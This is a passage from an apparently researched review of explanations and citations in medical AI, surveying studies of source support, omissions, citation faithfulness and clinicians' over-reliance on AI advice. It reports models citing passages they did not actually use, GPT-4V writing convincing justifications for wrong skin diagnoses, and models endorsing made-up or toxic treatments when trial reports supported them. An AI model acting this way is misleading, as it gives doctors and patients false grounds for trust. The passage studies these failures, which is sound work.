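Links into a patient's notes work in much the same way. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) presents ArchEHR-QA, which pairs patients' questions with hospital notes whose sentences are numbered, and each answer cites those numbers. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes the tasks as picking the smallest set of note sentences that supports an answer, writing an answer of at most 75 words from them, and matching each sentence of a given answer to its evidence. The dataset also labels which note sentences are essential, so a scorer can tell when a system has missed one, but a doctor reading the answer on a ward doesn't have those labels.

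A link to the notes shows only that the notes contain the statement. If earlier software entered a wrong diagnosis in the record, a later system can cite that entry accurately.

For scans, a system can attach a box on the image to a sentence in its report, such as "consolidation in the left lower lobe". The box marks where the system places the finding in the patient's lung, so a radiologist's outline is a proper test of it. A heat map may look similar, but it describes the model rather than the lung. Boxes work less well for normal findings, because a sentence such as "no collapsed lung" doesn't correspond to a single region. An abnormality that the system fails to report also gets no box.

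### How often sources support the statements

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three problems with cited sources: a source may not exist, may not support the statement, or may not suit the reader's situation. Readers don't always check for all three. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians described judging an answer by how reliable its sources were, which gave them a sense of security. But a source from a reliable journal may still not support the statement.

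Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an automated test called SourceCheckup, described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* GPT-4 wrote a question from each of 1,200 pages taken from the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum. Five commercial systems answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with all the sources listed in that answer. A statement passed if at least one source supported it. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time.

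The systems without web access gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search didn't have this problem, but its sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Across the five systems, that share ranged from about 50% to 90%. The scoring was also generous, because a reader who opened only the link nearest to a sentence would sometimes miss the source that supported it.

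These systems date from January 2024. Invented sources are now less common, but the mismatch between statements and sources persists. *Verifiable by Construction* tested 14 newer models on 222 questions drawn from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The table shows five of these models. Each figure is a share of all the statements the model made.

| Model | Has an exact quote | Quotes fully support it | Quotes or other text the model read support it |
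|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately almost every time, but most of its quotes did not fully support the statements they accompanied. The missing support was usually elsewhere in the guideline sections it had read, so its low score mostly reflects poorly chosen quotes rather than made-up claims. A busy doctor would still have to find that support herself. Zhang and colleagues call their set-up close to a best case, because they wrote each question from a guideline section that contained the answer.

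The more serious failure, citing the wrong paper, recurs on harder questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. With a second automated judge, the last figure was 10.6%.

The public encounters such links mostly through search engines. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements that could be checked, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped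 head, the overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews without any sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

Tools made for clinicians may do better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts who already used OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, rated it more verifiable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their familiarity with the service may have raised its rating, and a rating of verifiability does not show how many of the statements the sources support.

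### A recommendation with four statements

Suppose the man with the letter turns out to have pneumonia. A system recommends five days of amoxicillin and gives four reasons, each with a link. The case and its sources are invented.

| Statement | Linked source | What the doctor finds there |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe | The radiologist's report | The same finding |
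| His kidney function is normal | Yesterday's blood test | A normal result |
| Amoxicillin is the first choice for mild pneumonia | A current guideline | The same recommendation |
| Five days of treatment work as well as ten | A published trial | A comparison of two doses, both given for seven days |

The doctor opens all four links and finds that the last one leads to a real trial, but the trial did not compare five days with ten. She might look for a better source and find that five days is enough, in which case the statement was true and only the citation was wrong.

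A dentist's letter from 2011 in the same record describes a severe allergic reaction to penicillin. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the recommendation could kill him. None of the four statements mentions allergies, and none of the links leads to the letter. If the developer replaced the faulty citation with a sound one, the answer would score 100% for support but be just as dangerous.

Retrieval could easily cause this omission. The program looks for passages that resemble a question about treating pneumonia, and a letter about a tooth abscess doesn't resemble it much, so the language model may never receive the letter. Readers can use links to catch a false statement by comparing it with its source, but links don't help them notice a missing fact, because there is no statement to check.

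Omissions are common. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions but only five hallucinations (statements that the record did not support). In another evaluation, 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. In the Google audit, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost against doctors' marking schemes.

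To find omissions, a checker has to start from the record instead of the answer. The *OmitEHR* method ranks the sentences in the record by importance, has a language model check whether the summary covers the top ones, and shows the user any that are missing. This would catch the man's allergy if the sentence about it in the dentist's letter ranked high enough. A system could also be required to state "no drug allergies found" and list the documents it searched. That would give the doctor a claim to dispute, but she could confirm it only by searching the record herself.

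*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also scores how a system searched. Its 750 cases are questions about real, anonymised hospital records, such as whether staff followed a protocol. The system must cite the evidence for its verdict, and is also scored on whether it consulted the evidence the case required. The 16 systems tested reached the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When the researchers gave no credit for right verdicts reached through prohibited shortcuts, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points. For the worst-affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved such a shortcut.

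### When the source is wrong

A link can also lead to a source that supports the statement but is untrustworthy. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested this with the MedCounterFact dataset. They started with 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, each paired with reports of real clinical trials. In both the question and the reports, they replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The 809 resulting items included trials that appeared to support heroin or a bowling ball as a treatment.

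None of the nine models refused to answer. Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trial supported, regardless of how the treatment had been altered. When the treatment was a toxic substance, up to 80% of the written reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong. Some models' reasoning mentioned a problem but explained it away, in one case by suggesting that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

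Warnings helped only a little. When the prompt urged scepticism, replacing the real treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Mo and colleagues also had a second model flag implausible evidence, but the two small models they tested still tended to follow that evidence.

The task partly encourages this behaviour, because its question is what "these studies" show, and a literal reader would answer accordingly. Mo and colleagues agree that models should usually stick to the evidence they receive. The models were also small or are now out of date; the main commercial ones were GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a patient who asked about heroin would want a warning, and checking the links would not provide one, because every statement would match its source. More ordinary versions of the problem, such as a withdrawn trial or an outdated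 guideline, would be much harder to spot than a SIM card.

### Whether the source produced the answer

If a user follows a link and finds that the cited passage supports the statement, the statement is as trustworthy as the passage. This check does not show whether the model used the passage to produce the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and helped cause it.

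A model may cite a document that it did not use to reach its answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may read "Berlin" in a retrieved document and cite that document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then look for a document that agrees. The answer and the citation are the same in both cases.

To detect the second kind of behaviour, they took a few words from an answer by the model Command R+, added them to a passage the model had not cited, and asked the question again. The model then cited that passage for the same statement in 57% of cases when the passage was on a relevant topic, and in 12% when it came from a random document.

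In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found lower rates. In their example, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cites an article about him. The researchers then add "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cites the cartoon instead. The model switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model given extra training to search for correct answers did no better overall.

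Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful. That description is slightly stronger than the test supports. The test shows how often matching words can lead to a citation, but not which passage, if any, produced the original answer. None of the questions was specifically medical.

Medical evidence on this point is indirect and mixed. In MedCounterFact, the trial reports clearly changed the models' answers. But in the Google audit, overviews whose sources supported more of their statements were no more accurate, and those without any sources scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may find links to fit an answer it has already written, but they cannot tell which from their data.

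A hospital could test its own system by altering the cited passage and asking the same question again. If the altered passage recommends a different drug but the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that passage, unless another retrieved passage contained the old recommendation. The result would apply only to that question.

Links are no more useful for predicting the model's next answer. If the model took the man's diagnosis from the family doctor's letter, it could still link to his chest pain and a guideline on clots. If the letter had suggested pneumonia, the model could have found equally sound links for that. The doctor could confirm every link and still have no warning that her next patient's diagnosis may also depend on what someone wrote in a letter.

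## What happens when clinicians and patients read explanations

An explanation, faithful or not, has little effect if readers ignore it. To learn what readers do, researchers give people cases with and without AI advice, make sure that some of the advice is wrong, and count the correct answers. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following an AI output that one should have rejected. If an explanation helps people check the output, those who see it should over-rely less than those who see only the output.

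### Heat maps from a biased model

A doctor who saw the scanner marker highlighted on a heat map might distrust the 87%. Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar idea in a randomised trial published in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, blood results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

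The clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the predictions changed that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
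| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps seemed to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have done slight harm or undone more than half of the damage. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than a non-significant result allows. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from language models, makes the safer claim that the explanations did not eliminate the effect. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians would still have lost about four points because of the biased model.

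The accuracy figures don't show why the heat maps helped so little. Some maps may have looked reasonable regardless of how the model worked. For example, a COVID-19 model that is given only cropped lungs will produce a reasonable-looking map because the map can only highlight lung. Other maps may have looked odd to clinicians who didn't know what that implied.

### Four ways to present a skin diagnosis

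*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xuhai Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared heat maps with other displays. In the study, 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma or harmless. Another 153 participants, all primary care physicians, had the harder task of naming a skin disease in their own words. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 with the same main figures for lay people.

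One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images with the same label, or a written explanation. Some participants judged each image before seeing the AI's output, and others saw the output from the start.

A classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and asked it to explain the diagnosis, so its explanation could match how the classifier had reached that diagnosis only by luck. GPT-4V also justified wrong diagnoses as it did right ones. When the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". According to Xuhai Xu and colleagues, such explanations rarely invented a feature but often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to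 see, so a reader who looked back at the photograph would probably have found something that fitted the explanation.

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with AI. The changes, in percentage points, depended on the display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
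| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays rank in the same order in every column. Those that led people to follow good advice more often also led them to follow bad advice more often, and written explanations had the largest effect on both. The evidence that written explanations did extra harm is moderate. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the loss was 4.8 points greater with written explanations than with the prediction alone (interval 0.3 to 9.3). Overall, written explanations had no significant advantage over the prediction alone.

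Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations still raised lay accuracy about 12 points more than poorly rated heat maps did, so lay readers evidently did not need a good argument. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay readers found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

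### How a better average can hide weaker scrutiny

The AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12 images that each lay person saw, or 83.3%. The overall gains follow from that figure:

$$\text{written: } 0.833 \times 13.4 - 0.167 \times 21.1 \approx 7.7$$

$$\text{prediction only: } 0.833 \times 8.6 - 0.167 \times 14.6 \approx 4.7$$

Now suppose that the effects stayed the same while the AI's accuracy, $p$, changed. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and costs 6.5 when it is wrong. The two displays do equally well when

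$$4.8\,p = 6.5\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{6.5}{11.3} \approx 0.58.$$

If these effects held, written explanations would give higher average accuracy than bare predictions with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. At 58%, both displays leave people less accurate than they would be with no AI. The written explanation starts to help at about 61% and the bare prediction at about 63%, so written explanations would give the higher average for every AI accurate enough to help. A developer who compared only averages would always choose them, even though readers would lose 21 correct answers per 100 wrong outputs, compared with 15 for the bare prediction.

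The effects would probably change somewhat with a weaker model. People who saw more errors might become warier, and the images it got wrong might be easier for people to judge. The calculation also counts every mistake equally. Most of the lay participants' improvement came from recognising harmless moles, but a missed melanoma harms a patient far more than a needless appointment.

### Whether expertise protected the physicians

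Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written explanations. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. The averages support this, but the difference was not statistically significant.

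Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall. According to Xu, a physician checks the AI's reasons against what she already knows, whereas a lay person may use them to form an initial opinion.

This may well be right, but accuracy was a poor way to test it here. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could barely lower their accuracy. For example, a physician who mistakes a Lyme disease rash for ringworm, then switches to the AI's equally wrong suggestion of eczema, has followed bad advice with no change in her score. Lay people started near 70%, so following wrong advice would noticeably lower their scores.

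The team therefore also compared physicians with 320 medical students. They classed a participant as deferential if she was wrong every time the AI was wrong, and found more deferential participants among the students. This is better evidence because both groups did the same task. But the measure also includes people who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong on their own. Each physician saw two or three images on which the AI was wrong. If she ignored the AI and had the average accuracy of 11.5% on those images, she would have a 69% to 78% chance of being classed as deferential. The same flaw weakens the finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with.

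Among physicians given written explanations, seeing the AI first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. The order was randomly assigned, so differences in skill should largely cancel out. However, the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 people in each, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. The order made no difference to final accuracy in either population. Columbia DBMI nevertheless calls it the firewall's weak point, an interpretation that should be tested in a larger trial.

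Written explanations gave physicians a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could matter even if their diagnoses were no better, because a physician who knows when she is unsure can ask a dermatologist.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable result for written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to type a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases, based on a few lines of history and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups received GPT-4's output, one as an answer with little or no explanation, one as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one as a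 chain-of-thought.

Radiologists who read the chain-of-thought scored 12.2 points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the answer, though the interval for the second difference ran from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on what the radiologists followed make this doubtful.

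| | Answer only | Five diagnoses | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

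Radiologists who saw a chain-of-thought followed wrong diagnoses as often as colleagues who saw only an answer, which suggests that the reasoning did not help them catch errors. The answer-only group also had some wrong diagnoses with correct explanations, and followed 25.0% of those. With these included, the group sizes imply that radiologists followed 34 of 120 wrong diagnoses (28%) in the answer-only format and 28 of 92 (30%) with a chain-of-thought.

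The chain-of-thought appears to prevent over-reliance better only when compared with the list of five options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes doctors less likely to think of others, which is plausible. But GPT-4 was wrong on seven cases in the list format and on four with a chain-of-thought, so the comparison partly reflects which cases it got wrong.

Part of the 7.2-point advantage must come from GPT-4 itself, which was right on one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. If radiologists were right about 92% of the time when the AI was right, and never when it was wrong, that extra case would add 0.05 × 92, or 4.6 points. The true figure is lower because radiologists get some cases right despite bad advice. Much of the remainder could come from their greater willingness to follow right diagnoses. They were no less willing when the explanation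 was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), so this willingness doesn't seem to come from careful checking.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats in two ways. First, they used a regression to adjust for whether its diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists shown the chain-of-thought still had about 1.7 times the odds of a right answer compared with those shown the answer alone. Second, they kept only the cases on which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format, or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with a chain-of-thought, 89.6% with the answer alone and 95.8% with the list of five, compared with 77.6% without AI. The advantage of the chain-of-thought was no longer significant, and the list, previously the worst format, scored slightly higher than the others.

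Spitzer and colleagues point out that matching also discards the cases where the AI's help could make the most difference. The percentages and group sizes are consistent only with eight cases remaining, and GPT-4 was probably right on most or all of them, given the high scores. The matched comparison is therefore too small to show that the reasoning has no effect, and it can hardly test whether reasoning helps people catch errors.

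Radiologists still did better with the combination of a slightly more accurate model and a chain-of-thought, and it is reasonable to prefer that combination to a bare answer from the same version of GPT-4. Spitzer and colleagues attribute its success to better detection of errors, but the evidence supports this only in the comparison with the list of five. In the comparison with the bare answer, the evidence suggests that radiologists agreed more with correct advice but did not scrutinize advice any better.

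### Errors planted in a language model's advice

In other trials, researchers planted the mistakes themselves, so they controlled how many outputs were wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

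Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The second group's advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points if the sound recommendations helped both groups equally. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the AI. The course did not prevent flawed advice from lowering scores, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unknown whether the course helped.

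In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to direct physicians' attention to suspect answers. They gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave no reasons for ChatGPT's answer, but unlike GPT-4V's paragraphs about moles, it could change depending on whether the answer was wrong.

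Both trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while the physician was still gathering information from a simulated patient. It also reports a sign of over-reliance. It is easy to overestimate over-reliance in any of these experiments, because a doctor can reach the same wrong diagnosis without help. Some of Spitzer's radiologists, for instance, would probably have made the same mistakes without GPT-4.

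### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

Links to sources ought to help doctors scrutinize an answer better than prose alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians working in dermatology used such links. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

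In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought that none of the sources supported the model, but in 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought that at least one did. These physicians had been asked to check the sources before deciding, which doctors on a ward may not do.

The difference is striking, but it doesn't show that the citations caused it. Every physician saw citations, and decisions were grouped by whether the physician thought the source supported the answer. A physician already persuaded by the answer might have read the source more generously. The questions may also have been harder where a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Only a trial that randomly varied the citations could separate these possibilities.

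Apparent support was usually a good cue, so relying on it was reasonable. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one source, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But the cue failed in the cases where a physician most needed a warning. Chanda and colleagues found that apparent support also made physicians more likely to adopt correct advice. Physicians who had been wrong adopted it 76.9% of the time with apparent support and 34.0% without.

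### Why the results disagree

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Thirteen tested whether explanations improved performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This count gives small trials the same weight as large ones, but it shows that no single result should settle whether explanations help.

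Some of the variation comes from who is reading. Expertise usually helps, but it doesn't protect readers as fully as a "firewall" would. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The review reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest, and the experiment didn't involve explanations. Still, the very experienced readers started with a high score, unlike Xu's physicians, and lost almost half of it.

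Experts can also gain from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Individual results varied, with 34 dermatologists improving and 20 getting worse. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. This may be because using an explanation takes knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply.

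The difficulty of the task also matters, both because doctors who score low without AI have less accuracy to lose and because doctors who are unsure of the right treatment have less to check an explanation against. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1% of their decisions. On other tasks, doctors rely on the AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. More persuasive explanations of right answers might have helped these physicians.

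Explanations also differ in what they allow a reader to check. A heat map shows a location, a source can be compared with the claim, and GPT-4V wrote paragraphs arguing for a conclusion it had been given. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared kinds of explanation directly. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice that either pointed to a specific area or gave more general reasoning with images from earlier patients. The kind of explanation affected their accuracy and their trust in the AI.

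Hardly any of these trials measured whether the explanations were faithful. Spitzer and colleagues graded explanations for medical correctness, and dermatologists in Xu's study rated them on correctness and usefulness for diagnosis, but neither grade shows what led to the model's output. The trials are therefore good evidence about how people respond to the explanations that systems now produce, but much weaker evidence about what doctors would do with an explanation known to be faithful.

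The same behaviour can count as a success or a failure, depending on which outcome a study measures. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* looked at lay readers of radiology reports who would otherwise have misunderstood them. When the AI was right, 88.9% reached the correct reading with explanations and 76.4% without. This is a real benefit, but explanations that only persuaded readers to follow the AI would produce it too, as happened with the lay people judging moles. Agreement with the AI is an even worse measure. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with it, although the explanations contained errors. Of the 13 studies of performance in the review by Jackson and colleagues, those that reported only an average could not have detected the pattern in Xu's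 table. However, three studies in the review found that explanations made wrong advice more damaging.

Studies need to measure what readers do with an explanation, not just ask them about it. The radiologists in Spitzer's study rated the three formats about equally helpful, but they followed wrong diagnoses far more often with the list of five than with the other two. Prinster and colleagues likewise found that the kind of explanation affected physicians without their realizing it.

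## What a real check requires, and what regulators ask for

People in these trials followed a good deal of wrong advice, whichever explanation they saw. Whether a doctor can reject a wrong output depends largely on things outside the explanation. In the case of the man with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, the doctor needs to have the dentist's letter about his allergy, know that amoxicillin is a penicillin, have a few minutes to look, and have the authority to prescribe something else. Someone also has to tell her when the system has been wrong, so that she knows how carefully to check it next time.

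### Evidence, skill, time, authority and feedback

The letter helps because the system's answer did not depend on it. Without such evidence, the doctor can only compare the answer with the sources the system chose, and it might match them all and still be wrong. Some evidence is more independent than other evidence. If she rereads the blood results that the system used, she may catch a misreading, but not a sample that the laboratory labelled with the wrong name. Asking the man whether a medicine has ever made him ill would check both the record and the system's answer.

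Evidence is little use to someone who can't interpret it. In the mole study, lay people could see the photograph and still did much worse when the AI was wrong. Less skilled users may also need explanations more. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care discussed software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. Two mentioned experience as a factor, and one said that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Junior staff are probably also the least able to recognise a bad explanation.

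A user who lacks time may be unable to check an explanation even when the other conditions are met. A doctor treating suspected sepsis won't read a dentist's letter from 2011. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance for developers and FDA staff, the FDA reasons that people over-rely on automated suggestions more in urgent situations because they cannot adequately consider other information.

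A doctor who spots an error also needs to be free to act on it. One junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because other staff trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. A nurse who always has to justify going against an alert, but never following one, will probably follow some that she doubts.

Eleven of the 14 participants linked their trust to repeated use and to seeing how predictions turned out. But outcomes can be misleading. The software in the study gives up to eight hours' warning, so staff may treat the patient in time, which makes a correct alert look like a false alarm. Rare errors are also easy to miss. A system that is wrong in one case out of 50 on average has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in a doctor's first 50 cases, and she could reasonably conclude that it is safer than it is. The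 evidence on authority and feedback comes mainly from interviews, which show what clinicians believe but not whether they would catch more errors.

### Explanations that stay closed

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV clinicians in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The clinicians tried a prototype that showed a patient's risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus. An optional view used LIME to list the factors behind the prediction. LIME scores each factor by fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs for cases similar to the patient's.

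One participant interviewed about the HIV prototype would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression. Rahman and colleagues similarly suggest that senior intensive-care staff look at explanations mainly when an output surprises them. This habit saves time, and when the two disagree, either the clinician or the system is probably wrong. But the prototype was a mock-up with preset risk levels, so the interviews can't show how often clinicians would do this with a working system.

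A clinician with this habit misses every error she shares with the model. The same participant noticed that an entry such as "injection drug use 2022" might date from 2020, and wanted the screen to show when staff had recorded it. Suppose the patient stopped injecting years ago. The model rates him as high risk because of the old entry, and the clinician agrees because she has read the same entry. She therefore doesn't open the explanation, which would name the entry. Even if she did, she would need to ask the patient whether he still injects drugs.

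Some of the HIV clinicians wanted explanations for a different purpose, to help them decide what to do. One imagined a patient with a 67% risk of failure, with homelessness accounting for 15% of that risk, and said a social worker could then try to find him housing. An explanation must be faithful to be used this way, but that is not enough, because a feature score shows what moved the prediction, and changing that feature may not change the patient's outcome. For example, asthma lowered the predicted risk in the pneumonia model, but asthma does not make pneumonia less dangerous.

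Rahman and colleagues also showed participants explanations of the same alert from two different methods. For one patient, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the three factors from the other method did. Participants were not very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. That response is sensible, but all the alerts in the exercise were correct, so it did not test whether conflicting explanations would help anyone notice a false alert.

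### Forty recommendations a day

If a doctor receives 40 AI recommendations a day and needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes two hours. Unless the software saves her that much time elsewhere, her day gets longer, so in practice she will check only some of them.

The following numbers are invented. In a five-day week, 20 of the 200 recommendations she receives are wrong, and in 8 of those cases she would have made the same mistake herself. She disagrees with 30 recommendations, including the other 12 wrong ones. A separate warning signal flags 40 recommendations, including 4 of the 8 errors she would have made and 6 of the other 12.

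| What she checks | Checks per week | Time | Wrong recommendations among them | Errors she shares among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 10 hours | 20 | 8 |
| A random fifth | 40 | 2 hours | 4 | 1.6 on average |
| Only disagreements | 30 | 1.5 hours | 12 | 0 |
| Only flagged cases | 40 | 2 hours | 10 | 4 |
| Disagreements and flagged cases | 61 | about 3 hours | 16 | 4 |

The last row assumes that flags and disagreements overlap only by chance among the correct recommendations. Checking disagreements finds the most errors per hour, although the 1.5 hours doesn't include the time she needs to form her own opinion on all 200. Checking the flagged cases too doubles the time and includes half of the errors that she would otherwise never question. She also needs new information in those cases, because she will probably agree with the system again if she only rereads the same note.

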